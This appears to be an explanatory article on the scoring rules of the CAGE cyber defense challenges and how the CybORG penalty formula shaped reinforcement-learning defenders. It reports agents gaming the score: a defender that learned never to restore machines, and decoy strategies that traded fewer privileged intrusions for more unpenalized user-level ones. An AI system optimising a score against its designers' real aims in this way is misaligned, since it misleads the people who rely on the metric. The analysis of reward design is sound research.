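# Scoring rules of the CAGE cyber defense challenges and the behaviors they rewarded

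## The CAGE challenges and the simulator they run in

The CAGE challenges are four public competitions to build software that defends a computer network without a human operator. CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, the name of a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each challenge the group writes a scenario, publishes the code and ranks the entries by a single score. A defending agent starts at zero and loses points when things go wrong on the simulated network, so the best possible score is zero. The penalized events and the size of the penalties changed over the series.

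TTCP issued the *Call for Submissions* for the first challenge on 20 August 2021, asking for a defender of a small enterprise network. The call for the second followed on 1 April 2022, with the same network layout and more actions for both sides. In September 2022 TTCP opened the third challenge, in which several agents together protect a communications network formed by drones. The fourth came out on 20 February 2024. It is set in a military base that coordinates drone patrols, and five agents each guard their own part of the base's networks.

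That last competition closed in May 2024, but its scenario is still in use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe it as the benchmark researchers use to compare learned multi-agent defenders. They know of no network defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning, the training method most entrants used. Nearly all the evidence that such a defender could work comes from simulators and small testbeds, so a simulator's scoring rules matter more than they otherwise would.

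All four challenges run in CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) set out to build a tool that could train agents quickly in simulation and then test them in emulation, on virtual machines with real operating systems. Only the simulator was released publicly. Nyberg and Johnson (2024) report in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* that the developers have confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped.

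A host in CybORG is a Python object that records an operating system, running processes, open ports, and user accounts with their privileges. Exploiting a host means changing entries in that record. In the first two challenges, time moves in discrete steps. At each step, the attacker and defender each choose one action, and the simulator works out the result. *Competitive RL for ACO*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, calls this treatment of time the simulator's worst abstraction and says it would by itself prevent a trained defender from transferring to a real network.

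### Learning from a score

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (here, a summary of what looks suspicious on each host), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. An episode is one game of fixed length. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network after each batch so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely.

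Written out, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count a little more than late ones. The leading entries to Challenge 2 all used some form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that limits how far any one batch of games can move the policy.

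That sum includes only the rewards. A challenge's designers may care about whether users can get on with their work, or about a tidy recovery after an attack, but these concerns shape the policy only to the extent that the reward reflects them. A trained agent will also give up a useful action if the action loses points and using it never made up for that loss in the training games.

The Canadian thesis used the penalties of the CAGE challenge on a smaller network, with games of 12 steps, and trained its first defender against an attacker that chose actions at random. Such an attacker rarely breaks into anything, so almost the only way for the defender to lose points was to use its own Restore action, which resets a host and carries a penalty. The defender learned never to use it and lost an average of 0.02 points per game, which was close to perfect by the only measure used in its training.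 The thesis then trained an attacker against this defender, and the defender lost 56.20 points per game.

### The network and the attack

Challenges 1 and 2 share a network of 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, User0 to User4. The enterprise subnet has three servers that support the user machines and one machine that represents the defender's workplace. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the organisation (a factory in Challenge 2) depends on for its work. Firewalls allow traffic only between certain subnets, so an attacker coming from the user machines has to take over an enterprise server before it can reach the operational subnet.

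CybORG follows the military convention of calling the attacker red and the defender blue. The red agent begins every episode with full control of User0, and the blue agent cannot remove it from that machine. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024), by members of the team that won Challenge 1, explains the rule as a guard against trivial solutions. Without it, a defender could clean one machine in the first step and have nothing to do for the rest of the game. Under the rule, the blue agent can push the attacker back to User0 any number of times, but the attack starts again from there.

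Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' own account of Challenge 2, break a successful attack into five steps:

1. Scan a subnet to discover which hosts are on it.
2. Scan one of those hosts for open ports and running services.
3. Exploit a vulnerable service, which normally gives user-level access, a limited foothold on the host.
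4. Escalate to privileged access, meaning root or administrator control.
5. Use Impact to disrupt the service the host provides.

The red agent repeats the first four steps as it moves across the network. Impact is the goal of the attack, and on the operational server it brings the largest penalty in the game.

An exploit can fail, but escalation after a successful exploit never does, so the blue agent has to act between steps 3 and 4 or face an attacker with full control. Kiely and colleagues give the exploit a small chance of yielding root access immediately, which leaves the blue agent no time to act between the two steps. In the version of CybORG that the Canadian thesis used, immediate root access was very common on user machines and almost never happened on operational ones.

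### What the defender can do

The blue agent chooses one action per step from the following list.

| Action | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | None | Does nothing. |
| Monitor | Whole network | Collects activity that the system has flagged as malicious. |
| Analyse | One host | Inspects the host's files and processes for signs of the attacker. |
| Remove | One host | Kills malicious processes. Clears user-level access but fails against privileged access. |
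| Restore | One host | Resets the host to a known good state. Clears privileged access too, but interrupts the host's users and costs points. |
| Decoy | One host | Starts a fake service, against which any exploit fails. |

Sleep and Monitor have nearly the same effect, and Nyberg and Johnson treat both as passing the turn. The blue agent has to choose among the other actions because its steps are limited. While it spends a step inspecting one host, it repairs nothing and the red agent continues its attack.

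The defender also has to act without seeing the true state of the network. Entrants normally worked with a condensed observation of 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four encode the type of activity observed on the host, and the other two encode the level of access the attacker appears to have. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) says that the software produces this summary by comparing each new observation with a baseline from the start of the episode and flagging what has changed, taking the defender's own previous actions into account. The summary can lag behind events. In the thesis's version of the game, an exploit triggers an alert, but the attacker's later actions on the host stay hidden until the defender spends a step on Analyse. A blue agent that has just seen an alert may therefore not know whether Remove will still work or Restore is needed.

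A third agent, the green agent, represents ordinary users. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes its role as simulating user activity and producing false alarms for the defender. Nyberg and Johnson point out that the official evaluation of Challenge 2 left it out. When a blue agent restores a server in that evaluation, it receives a fixed penalty to represent the disruption, but no simulated user loses any work.

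Decoys were the main addition in Challenge 2, but TTCP had already extended Challenge 1 with a blue decoy action called Misinform in November 2021. Foley and Highnam list setting up decoy services among their winning agent's options. Challenge 2 expanded this into separate actions that each imitate a different service, such as an Apache web server or an SSH login. The documentation lists seven types, but the code contains eight.

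Decoys made the problem much larger. The blue agent has 145 possible actions at every step, and 104 of them are decoys. It can use Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight decoys on each of 13 hosts, and the other two actions are Sleep and Monitor. Each decoy works only on some hosts, depending on the operating system and the ports in use, so part of the task is learning which decoys work where.

### The attackers and the final score

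The attackers in Challenge 2 are three red agents that follow fixed scripts and do not learn from the defender they face. B-line has the network layout built in and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander does not have the layout, so it works through one subnet at a time, trying to gain privileged access to every host before moving to the next subnet. It is slower than B-line but spreads further along the way, and it can reach the operational server within 50 steps if no defender hinders it. Sleep takes no action.

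Sleep tests whether a defender can recognise a quiet network. With no attacker, the only possible loss is the penalty for using Restore, so a defender that never restores a machine scores a perfect zero. The absence of the green agent makes this easier because there are no false alarms from users. The winner of Challenge 1 scored zero against Sleep at every episode length.

The organisers ran each submitted defender against each attacker in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, playing 1,000 episodes of each of the nine combinations of attacker and episode length. According to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which analyses two of the submitted agents in detail, they scored a defender by adding up the penalties within each episode, averaging those totals over the 1,000 episodes of each combination,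 and adding the nine averages together. The organisers received eighteen agents from teams and individuals and could evaluate sixteen of them.

The total adds the nine means without adjusting for episode length, so long episodes affect it most. The top agent in the results published by Kiely and colleagues lost about 3.5 points per episode against B-line over 30 steps and about 13.8 over 100. Against Meander, it lost about 5.6 and 16.6. Its six means against the two active attackers add up to roughly −54.6, and more than half of that comes from the two 100-step means. Meander accounts for more of the loss than B-line, even though B-line takes a more direct route to the operational server.

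## The penalty formula of Challenges 1 and 2

At every step of a Challenge 2 game, the simulator works out a penalty from the state of the network and the actions that both sides have just taken. Kiely and colleagues write the rule as

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

where R is the blue agent's reward for that step. H is the number of ordinary hosts on which the red agent has privileged access, and S is the number of servers on which it has such access. B is 1 if the blue agent used Restore in that step and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the red agent succeeded with Impact on the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H takes User0 out of the count, since the blue agent can never win that machine back.

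| Event | Points lost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access on User1 to User4 or on one of the three operational hosts | 0.1 per host | Every step while it lasts |
| Privileged access on one of the three enterprise servers or on the operational server | 1 per server | Every step while it lasts |
| Restore, on any host | 1 | Once per use |
| Impact on the operational server | 10 | Every step of disruption |

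If the red agent holds all eleven of these machines and is disrupting the operational server, the blue agent loses 14.7 points per step, most of them because of that server.

TTCP's call for submissions for Challenge 1 contains no penalty values. Kiely and colleagues describe how Challenge 2 extended the first challenge but mention no change to the penalties. The penalties therefore appear to have stayed the same, and the decoys added in Challenge 2 appear to have carried no penalty.

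### Where accounts of the formula differ

The developer guide for *cyborg_plus_plus*, the Alan Turing Institute's repaired version of the Challenge 2 simulator, describes the penalties a little differently. In the guide, the blue agent loses points when a host is "exploited", which could include user-level access. The Impact penalty also continues until the blue agent restores the operational server, whereas Kiely and colleagues count it in the steps in which the red agent carries out the action.

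On the first point, the evidence favours privileged access. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tie the penalty to administrator access. So do Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, who built a mathematical model of the game from its source code. In their model a host costs nothing until the attacker has root. (The simulator did not always apply the rule correctly: Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, report that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the host penalty.)

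The guide is probably right about Impact. In the model by Hammar and colleagues, a service that the attacker stops stays stopped, and the defender receives a penalty at every later step. Their printed equations contain no action that restores the service, so the guide is the better source for when the penalty ends.

Hammar and colleagues also differ from the other accounts on one penalty. They list 1 point per step for every machine in the operational subnet, including the three ordinary hosts. The guide, which takes its values from the scenario's configuration file, lists 0.1 for those hosts. The formula of Kiely and colleagues agrees with the guide, so 0.1 is the safer figure to use.

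The organisers' baseline results, which *Beyond CAGE* reproduces, are consistent with the formula. Against B-line, a defender that did nothing lost an average of 218.65 points in 30 steps, 480.17 in 50 and 1,134.03 in 100. The average loss grew by 13.08 points per step both between 30 and 50 steps and between 50 and 100. The guide describes B-line's route as one user machine, one of two enterprise servers, a further enterprise server and then the operational server. Once that attack is complete, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13.1 points per step, almost exactly the observed rate.

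These results fit both readings of Impact because the scripted attackers keep repeating the action. The readings would give different scores only for an attacker that used Impact once and then switched to another action.

### What costs nothing

Much of what happens in a game has no direct effect on the score:

- user-level access on any machine, however long it lasts
- scans and failed exploits by the attacker
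- Impact on any machine other than the operational server
- Analyse, Remove and all decoys, however often the defender uses them
- Sleep and Monitor

Analyse carries no penalty but takes up a step, and the formula can be used to work out when that step is worthwhile. Suppose the blue agent estimates a probability q that the attacker has privileged access to a server. Restoring the server immediately loses 1 point whether or not the attacker has access. Analysing it first loses nothing if the attacker does not have access. If the attacker does, the blue agent loses 1 point during the analysis and another for the restore, so the expected loss is 2q. Analysing first is better when q is below one half.

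For a user machine, the delay adds a penalty of only 0.1, so the expected penalty for inspecting first is 1.1q. This is below 1 unless the blue agent is more than about 91% sure that the machine is compromised. The calculation ignores what else the attacker may do during the extra step, but it shows that the penalties favour inspecting user machines first and repairing servers quickly.

The formula does not penalize Remove, so the blue agent has no scoring incentive to use it sparingly. It can apply Remove to a healthy machine or repeat it every step. Deploying decoys also carries no penalty, although in reality someone has to run and maintain a fake service.

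### Why zero is the ceiling

Every term in the formula is zero or negative, so a game's total score is zero only if the attacker never gains privileged access beyond User0 and the defender never uses Restore.

Against the passive attacker, Sleep, the formula reduces to −B. Kiely and colleagues report that almost all submitted agents scored exactly zero with no variance, and conclude that the agents recognised there was no threat. The score alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that spent the whole game setting up decoys, or tried to remove malware from clean machines at every step, would also score zero.

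A defender cannot average zero against an active attacker, because an exploit occasionally gives root access immediately. Hammar and colleagues provide a good estimate of the practical limit, and the best entries were already close to it. Their planner searches through future moves before each action, and they prove that its choices converge to the best possible ones as search time grows. At its best setting, it lost 3.37 points per game against B-line over 30 steps, while the winning Challenge 2 entry lost 3.57 in the same tests. *Beyond CAGE* trained a defender that could see the attacker's true state, without false alarms or missed attacks, and it still lost 54.73 points over the six combinations of active attacker and game length.

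### Exchange rates

Because the formula adds everything up in the same unit, it fixes how much of one kind of harm is worth another:

- One Restore costs as much as ten steps with the attacker in control of a user machine, or one step with the attacker in control of a server.
- One step of Impact costs as much as ten Restores, ten steps of a lost server or a hundred steps of a lost user machine.

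Losing all four user machines for an entire 100-step game costs 40 points, the same as four steps of Impact.

Let c be the penalty per step for losing a host, and n the number of steps for which a Restore keeps it clean, counting the step in which the blue agent uses Restore. Considering that host alone, the Restore avoids a penalty of cn and incurs a penalty of 1, so it reduces the total penalty when cn is greater than 1. At these rates, a user machine has to stay clean for more than ten steps and a server for more than one. For an operational server under Impact, c is 11, so a single clean step is enough.

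User machines rarely stay clean for that long. The attacker still has User0 and can retake a neighbouring machine with one exploit and one escalation, so a Restore may give only two or three clean steps, worth 0.2 or 0.3 points. Restore also removes any decoys on the host, which Hammar and colleagues include explicitly in their model, and the defender needs further steps to replace them. If nothing else mattered, the defender would do better to leave a user machine compromised for most of the game.

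A compromised user machine is still worth restoring because the attacker can use it to reach the servers. User1 and User2 lead to one enterprise server, and User3 and User4 lead to another. According to Hammar and colleagues' reading of the source code, escalating privileges on a machine reveals the next one on the route. An attack that starts with a penalty of 0.1 per step for a user machine can therefore lead to a penalty of 13.1.

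Suppose that restoring the machine reduces the probability of Impact by p. Even if Impact would last only one step, restoring lowers the expected penalty by 10p points, which exceeds the 1-point penalty for Restore when p is above 10%. If the full attack would otherwise run for the last 20 steps of the game, it would add 262 penalty points, and a reduction of less than half a percentage point is enough to justify Restore.

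### One episode under two responses

The attacker's onward movement quickly changes the sum of the penalties, as a simplified example shows. In this example, the attacker follows B-line's route, and its exploits always succeed but never give root immediately. It gains privileged access on User1 in step 1, and the game ends after step 12. The simulator counts the penalties at the end of each step.

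One defender does nothing. The other restores User1 in step 2 and again whenever the attacker tries to escalate. After each Restore, the attacker wastes one step on a move that fails because it has lost its access, then starts on User1 again. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, a Restore takes precedence over an escalation on the same host in the same step. The escalation would take precedence over a Remove.

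| Step | If the defender waits | Loss | Total | If the defender restores | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker escalates on User1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Attacker escalates on User1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Attacker scans Enterprise1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Defender restores User1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | Attacker exploits Enterprise1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Attacker's next move fails | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | Attacker escalates on Enterprise1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Attacker exploits User1 | 0 | 1.1 |
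| 5 | Attacker scans the subnet | 1.1 | 2.5 | Restore beats escalation | 1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Attacker scans Enterprise2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | Attacker's next move fails | 0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | Attacker exploits Enterprise2 | 1.1 | 4.7 | Attacker exploits User1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | Attacker escalates on Enterprise2 | 2.1 | 6.8 | Restore beats escalation | 1 | 3.1 |
| 9 | Attacker scans the operational server | 2.1 | 8.9 | Attacker's next move fails | 0 | 3.1 |
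| 10 | Attacker exploits the operational server | 2.1 | 11.0 | Attacker exploits User1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 11 | Attacker escalates on the operational server | 3.1 | 14.1 | Restore beats escalation | 1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | Attacker uses Impact | 13.1 | 27.2 | Attacker's next move fails | 0 | 4.1 |

If the attacker had stayed on User1, the total penalty would have been 1.2 points for waiting and 1.1 for a single Restore. When the attacker moves on, the totals are 27.2 for waiting and 4.1 for repeated restoring. Waiting has the lower running total only up to step 3, because the first server is lost by step 4.

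A late response also loses more points and takes more steps than an early one. After step 8, the attacker holds User1 and two enterprise servers. Clearing them takes three Restores, so the defender loses 3 points for the Restores alone and needs three steps, during which the attacker can keep moving.

The restoring defender in the table has an easier task than a real one because it always knows which machine to restore and when. The organisers tested a simple defender that reacted only to the latest observation and could repair machines only with Restore. Against B-line, it lost 184.34 points over 100 steps. Restore can account for at most 100 of those points, one per step, so at least 84 came from machines that the attacker had taken or disrupted. Over all the tests, this defender lost 823.89 points, while a defender that did nothing lost 3,112.20 and a basic agent trained with PPO lost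 95.47.

Entrants could also act earlier, using actions that carry no penalty, and lose fewer points than the table shows for restoring. If a decoy makes the first exploit fail, or Remove clears the host before the attacker escalates, the defender loses no points.

### The end of the game

Nothing after a game's last step affects the score. If the game ends just after the attacker gains control of the operational server, the defender doesn't lose the 10 points for Impact, even though the attacker may have been one step away from it. The defender also gets no credit for leaving the network clean.

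Repairs are therefore worth less as the game nears its end. In the worked example, if the game ended after step 3, restoring User1 in step 2 would incur a 1-point penalty and prevent 0.2 points of penalties. If the game lasted one more step, the Restore would prevent 1.3 points and be worthwhile. Restoring a server in the last step incurs the same penalty as leaving it compromised, unless the attacker is using Impact on it.

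The baseline results show the same effect against the slower attacker, Meander. In 30-step games, the defender that only restored lost 44.29 points, the one that did nothing lost 39.31, and one that picked its actions at random lost 33.43. But in 50-step games, restoring lost 85.75 points and doing nothing lost 267.60. The shorter game ends before most of the damage from a neglected intrusion reaches the score, so restoring looks like a bad policy.

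However, a policy cannot easily exploit the last few steps. The standard 52-bit observation contains only information about hosts, so it doesn't show how many steps remain unless an entrant adds a step counter.

Discounting makes distant penalties count for less during training than in the official score, which adds up the penalties without any discount. Hammar and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for both their planner and the PPO agent they compared it with. At that value, a penalty 50 steps ahead counts for about 60% of its size during training, and one 100 steps ahead for about 37%.

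### The flat price of Restore

Bates and colleagues say the blue agent loses 1 point for using Restore on any host because this disrupts ordinary users. Kiely and colleagues likewise describe the blue agent's objective as limiting the attacker's presence while keeping the network working.

The penalty for Restore also makes the choice between actions harder. If Restore, like Remove, carried no penalty, a defender could reset any suspicious machine, repeatedly if in doubt, and would have little reason to find out which kind of access the attacker had. Because Restore is penalized, a defender gains by acting early enough for Remove to work.

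The fixed 1-point penalty for a Restore doesn't reflect how much disruption the reset causes, which depends on who needs the machine. Resetting the operational server, which supports the factory's work, incurs the same penalty as resetting an unused laptop, which disrupts nobody. The penalty also doesn't account for how many people lose their work, how long the interruption lasts or whether it could wait until the evening. Because the simulator measures time in abstract steps, the ratio of ten steps per Restore can't be converted into minutes or hours.

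The problem is clearest with the operational server. The defender loses 10 points for every step in which the attacker disrupts the server's service with Impact, but only 1 point for interrupting the same service with Restore. Part of that gap is reasonable, because a planned reset is brief and removes the attacker, whereas Impact may continue for the rest of the game. But the factory needs the server in both cases, and the defender would lose the same 1 point for restoring a spare workstation.

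A fixed penalty has practical advantages. The organisers can apply it without modelling what each user is doing, and the official Challenge 2 evaluation had no simulated users whose losses it could have measured. Every entrant also faces the same known penalty. Varying the penalty by type of host would have been a modest improvement for little extra effort, and the formula already does this for privileged access. Challenge 4 later went further and deducted points for work that simulated users could not do.

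*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) extends the objection to dense rewards in general, which assign numbers to many states and actions. These numbers create equivalences that may be arbitrary, and designers find them harder to manage as the task grows. In the CAGE formula, halving the Restore penalty from 1 to 0.5 would also halve the number of clean steps needed to justify resetting a user machine, from ten to five. A defender trained with the lower penalty could learn to restore more often, even though the network, the attacker and the users were the same.

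## Decoy-heavy defenders in Challenge 2

Challenge 2 gave the defender 104 decoy actions, none of which carried a penalty, and several of the best entries relied heavily on them, largely because of how CybORG decides whether an exploit works. The lack of a penalty doesn't fully explain the preference, since Sleep and Monitor carried no penalty either and no successful defender was built around them.

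### How a decoy stops an attack

A decoy affects an attack in four steps:

1. The blue agent picks a host and a type of decoy. If the type suits the host's operating system and open ports, the simulator adds a fake service to the host.
2. The red agent scans the host and finds the fake service among the real ones.
3. The red agent picks one of these services and launches the matching exploit.
4. If the service is a decoy, the exploit fails and the attacker has wasted a step.

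The failed attempt can also alert the defender. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe an observation in which triggering a decoy changes that host's bits.

A decoy stays in place until the defender restores the host, so one step can protect a machine for the rest of the game. The defender has to place it in advance because, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, an exploit takes precedence over a decoy that reaches the same host in the same step. The start of the game is a good time to place decoys, because the attacker needs at least three actions to gain its first new foothold, and the defender has nothing to repair until then.

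Kiely and colleagues explain that decoys are appealing because the blue agent needs only one step to set one up, while the red agent usually needs at least two to discover that it is a decoy. On an otherwise undefended network, the defender loses 13.1 points per step once B-line has completed its attack. A decoy that delays the whole attack by two steps at the start therefore saves 26.2 points, if the game is long enough for the attack to finish.

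### The exploit ranking on one host

The attacker's choice in step 3 depends on a ranking of exploits written into the simulator's code. The appendix of *CybORG++* lists the ranks for every host. User2, a Windows machine, has two real services that an attacker can exploit and accepts four types of decoy.

| Rank | Service on User2 | Matching exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Femitter (decoy) | FTP directory traversal |
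| 4 | Tomcat (decoy) | HTTPS remote file inclusion |
| 3 | Apache (decoy) | HTTP remote file inclusion |
| 2 | Windows session manager (real) | EternalBlue |
| 1 | Windows service host (real) | BlueKeep |
| 0.1 | SSH (decoy) | SSH password guessing |

Higher numbers almost certainly have higher priority, although the Institute's guide says the opposite. In the guide's table, Enterprise1 and Enterprise2 accept only the Femitter decoy, a fake file server with rank 7, and every real exploit on those machines has a lower number. If lower numbers came first, Femitter would be almost useless there, yet successful defenders placed it often. The rest of this section assumes that higher numbers come first.

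Without decoys, the attacker's first choice on User2 is EternalBlue. It targets a service that runs under SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account, so a successful exploit should give privileged access immediately. BlueKeep targets a service that runs under a more limited account. The Femitter decoy ranks above both exploits, so it becomes the first choice and draws the attack away from the real services. The SSH decoy takes just as long to place but is much less effective because it ranks below both.

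The outcome also depends on chance. *Beyond CAGE* attributes much of the spread in its scores to the simulator's random seed, which affects how the red agent attacks and therefore how well each decoy works. As a hypothetical example, the attacker might take the highest-ranked option 75% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the rest.

| Decoys on User2 | Attempt hits a decoy | Attempt uses EternalBlue | Attempt uses BlueKeep |
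|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Femitter | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All four | 90% | 5% | 5% |

If exploits against real services always work, the attacker needs an average of four attempts to get past Femitter alone and ten to get past all four decoys. Femitter adds three attempts and each further decoy adds two, so the first decoy matters most, but the others are still useful if the defender has steps to spare.

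The best choice of decoy differs from host to host. The tables list only 33 working combinations of host and decoy, excluding User0 and the defender's own machine, so most of the 104 decoy actions do nothing useful. The operational server is easy to protect because its only real exploit has rank 0.1 and all four of its possible decoys rank higher. User1 is the hardest to protect because it runs a real file server with rank 7 and none of its possible decoys ranks above 4, so the attacker's first choice there is always a real service.

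### Who relied on decoys

Mindrake, which had won Challenge 1, took third place in Challenge 2 with a defender whose most frequent action was deploying a decoy. The defender has separate policies for B-line and Meander, and a controller that chooses between them. Kiely and colleagues found that it used six of the seven documented decoy types.

The second-place entry came from the Apple team that wrote *Beyond CAGE*. It combines 14 separately trained policies in five overlapping groups. Each group votes on an action, and a second vote decides among the groups' choices. This agent also deployed many decoys but concentrated on four types.

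The winner, from Cardiff University, spent far fewer of its steps on decoys and relied more on finding the attacker and using Remove. The leading scores were still close. According to *Beyond CAGE*, the winner lost 54.57 points in total, and Mindrake's three entries, which placed third to fifth, lost between 57.05 and 57.46.

Five of the Apple team's six submissions favoured decoys and lost between 57 and 74 points in the team's own tests. The sixth used Monitor too often and lost 120, although it avoided some obvious mistakes better than the others did. It never slept, never tried to remove malware from a clean machine and never acted on a host that the attacker couldn't reach. The team concluded that the type and placement of decoys probably mattered more than avoiding such errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sixth agent also used one policy to choose the action and another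 to choose the target, so its poor score may have had other causes.

The share of an agent's actions spent on decoys is an imperfect measure of how much it depends on decoys. An agent that sets up five good decoys and then spends 95 steps on other work has spent only 5% of its actions on decoys, but those five may have stopped most of the attacks.

### The winner's greedy rule

Bates and colleagues report that the Cardiff team simplified its decoy actions because its plain PPO agent had trouble choosing a suitable decoy for each host. The agent sometimes placed the same decoy twice or picked a weak one when a better one was available.

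This mistake is easy to understand because the standard observation doesn't show which decoys are already running. A policy that relies on it has no record of whether it placed Femitter on User2 ten steps ago. Hammar and colleagues describe the Cardiff agent as receiving extra inputs that recorded the decoys and scans on each host.

The team also replaced each host's separate decoy actions with a single one. When the agent chooses that action, a fixed rule places the most effective decoy still available on the host. The rule is "greedy" because it takes the best immediate option without planning ahead. On User2, it would place Femitter first, then the next best decoy if the agent chose the action again.

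Applying this change to all 13 hosts would reduce the number of actions from 145 to 54. The policy still has to learn when and where to place a decoy, but not which type works on each machine. The Alan Turing Institute adopted the same simplification in MiniCAGE, its faster version of the simulator.

The greedy rule builds human knowledge of the simulator into the agent from the start, including which exploits the attacker favours. The most effective decoy is the one that best exploits the attacker's ranking, and a defender of a real network wouldn't have such a list. Foley and colleagues point out that even in CybORG, the defender can't tell from a failed exploit which one the attacker tried. They suggest that a defender who knew the attacker's favourite could place decoys more effectively.

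At each step, Hammar and colleagues' planner estimates which hosts the attacker has compromised and discards actions that can't be useful. It considers placing a decoy only on a host that it estimates is clean and that isn't already running that decoy. On hosts that it estimates are compromised, it considers only repairs. The trained agents learned roughly the same pattern of using decoys before an intrusion and repairs afterward.

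### Fewer privileged exploits, more user-level ones

Claypoole and colleagues ran each of the two agents they studied for 9,000 evaluation episodes, the same number as in the official evaluation, and tracked how exploits turned out when decoys were present. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly, but often led to more exploits that gave user-level access.

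The 94% is the highest figure found, so it doesn't describe a typical host or game. It also counts only exploits that lead straight to privileged access. An attacker can still gain user-level access first and then escalate.

The ranking on User2 shows how the two effects can occur together. Without decoys, the attacker usually succeeds with EternalBlue, gains full control and moves on. With decoys, it stays longer and makes more attempts, some of which eventually succeed through BlueKeep, which gives only user-level access. If the defender then removes the attacker, it starts again and may achieve another user-level exploit. The number of user-level exploits can therefore rise even though the attacker makes less progress.

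This trade suits the scoring formula, which deducts nothing for user-level access. If an exploit gives the attacker privileged access to an enterprise server and the defender restores the server in the next step, the defender loses 1 point for the access and 1 for the Restore. If the exploit gives only user-level access, the defender loses nothing by removing the attacker before it escalates. If the attacker escalates first, the defender again loses at least 2 points.

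If the defender clears a user-level foothold in time with probability s, each user-level exploit has an expected loss of 2(1 − s) points, compared with 2 for a direct privileged exploit. The defender breaks even if it accepts 1/(1 − s) user-level exploits for each privileged exploit it blocks. For example, a defender that clears four out of five footholds in time breaks even at five user-level exploits. The calculation leaves out any further movement by the attacker, which makes blocking privileged access even more valuable.

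For a real organisation, the exchange would be less favourable. An intruder with an ordinary user's account may be able to read that person's files and email, or steal passwords that work elsewhere. Five brief intrusions of this kind could do more harm than one privileged intrusion on an unimportant machine. The formula doesn't penalise stolen data, so an agent has no reason to take this harm into account.

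### How decoy use varied

Kiely and colleagues found that decoys made up a larger share of the winner's actions in shorter games, while in longer games it relied more on identifying and removing the attacker. They suggest that the best strategy may change as a game goes on.

The pattern that Kiely and colleagues observed may also have a simpler explanation. Decoys stay in place, so an agent can set up most of them near the start. Placing ten decoys takes a third of the steps in a 30-step game but only a tenth in a 100-step game. The agent normally can't see how long the game will last, so it is probably not choosing a different plan for shorter games. An agent that used the same opening and then the same repairs in every game would produce this pattern.

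The second-placed agent's defence also varied with the attacker. It used many Femitter decoys against B-line, but a wider range of decoys and more Restores against Meander. Kiely and colleagues' explanation is that B-line persists with one fixed plan, so the defender can concentrate on a few successful decoys, while Meander requires a more varied response.

The host tables also help explain the choice of Femitter. B-line always passes through Enterprise2, and it also passes through Enterprise1 if it comes from User1 or User2. Femitter is the only decoy that works on either host. B-line never touches the three ordinary operational hosts, so decoys there would be wasted. Meander attacks many more machines, which run different operating systems and accept different decoys.

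### Are free decoys realistic?

The lack of a penalty for decoys is easy to criticise, because a real organisation has to buy or build them, keep them convincing and investigate the alerts they produce. Decoys can also endanger the systems they are supposed to protect. In CybORG, the defender installs fake services on working machines, including the server that the factory depends on. On a real server, each additional service could use up resources, conflict with other software or contain a flaw that gives the attacker another way in, so many organisations would want to keep decoys on separate machines.

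Attackers can also recognise decoys. A web server on a machine that has no reason to host a website looks suspicious, and a skilled intruder might test it before attacking. After one failure, a person would probably avoid similar services or switch to another method. The scripted attackers in Challenge 2 keep trying exploits according to the same ranking. (Challenge 4 later gave its attackers a way to detect decoys.)

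On the other hand, deception is a sound way to defend a network. Legitimate users have little reason to connect to a fake service, so a connection to one is a strong sign of an intruder. A decoy can reveal attackers and waste their time without interrupting anyone's work. Once an organisation has the necessary software, starting one more decoy may take very little effort.

The right penalty for a decoy also depends on the rest of the formula. If starting a decoy causes a hundredth as much disruption as a Restore, the correct penalty is 0.01, and rounding it to zero makes little difference. Zero may be roughly right for an ordinary decoy on a well-managed network, but it is harder to justify for an experimental service on the operational server, where a fault could stop production.

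The stronger objection is that decoys work too well. Any exploit against a decoy fails, the fake service never causes a fault, and the attacker doesn't learn to avoid it. The designers would have to change how decoys and attackers behave in the simulator, because a small penalty for placing decoys would fix none of these problems.

### Cheap in points and effective in the game

A test in *Beyond CAGE* helps to separate the two. The team swapped two enterprise servers with different operating systems but left the attack path and the scoring unchanged, so decoys still carried no penalty. The host tables show that the Linux server and the Windows servers have no working decoys in common, so the decoys the agents had learned to place on the swapped machines no longer worked.

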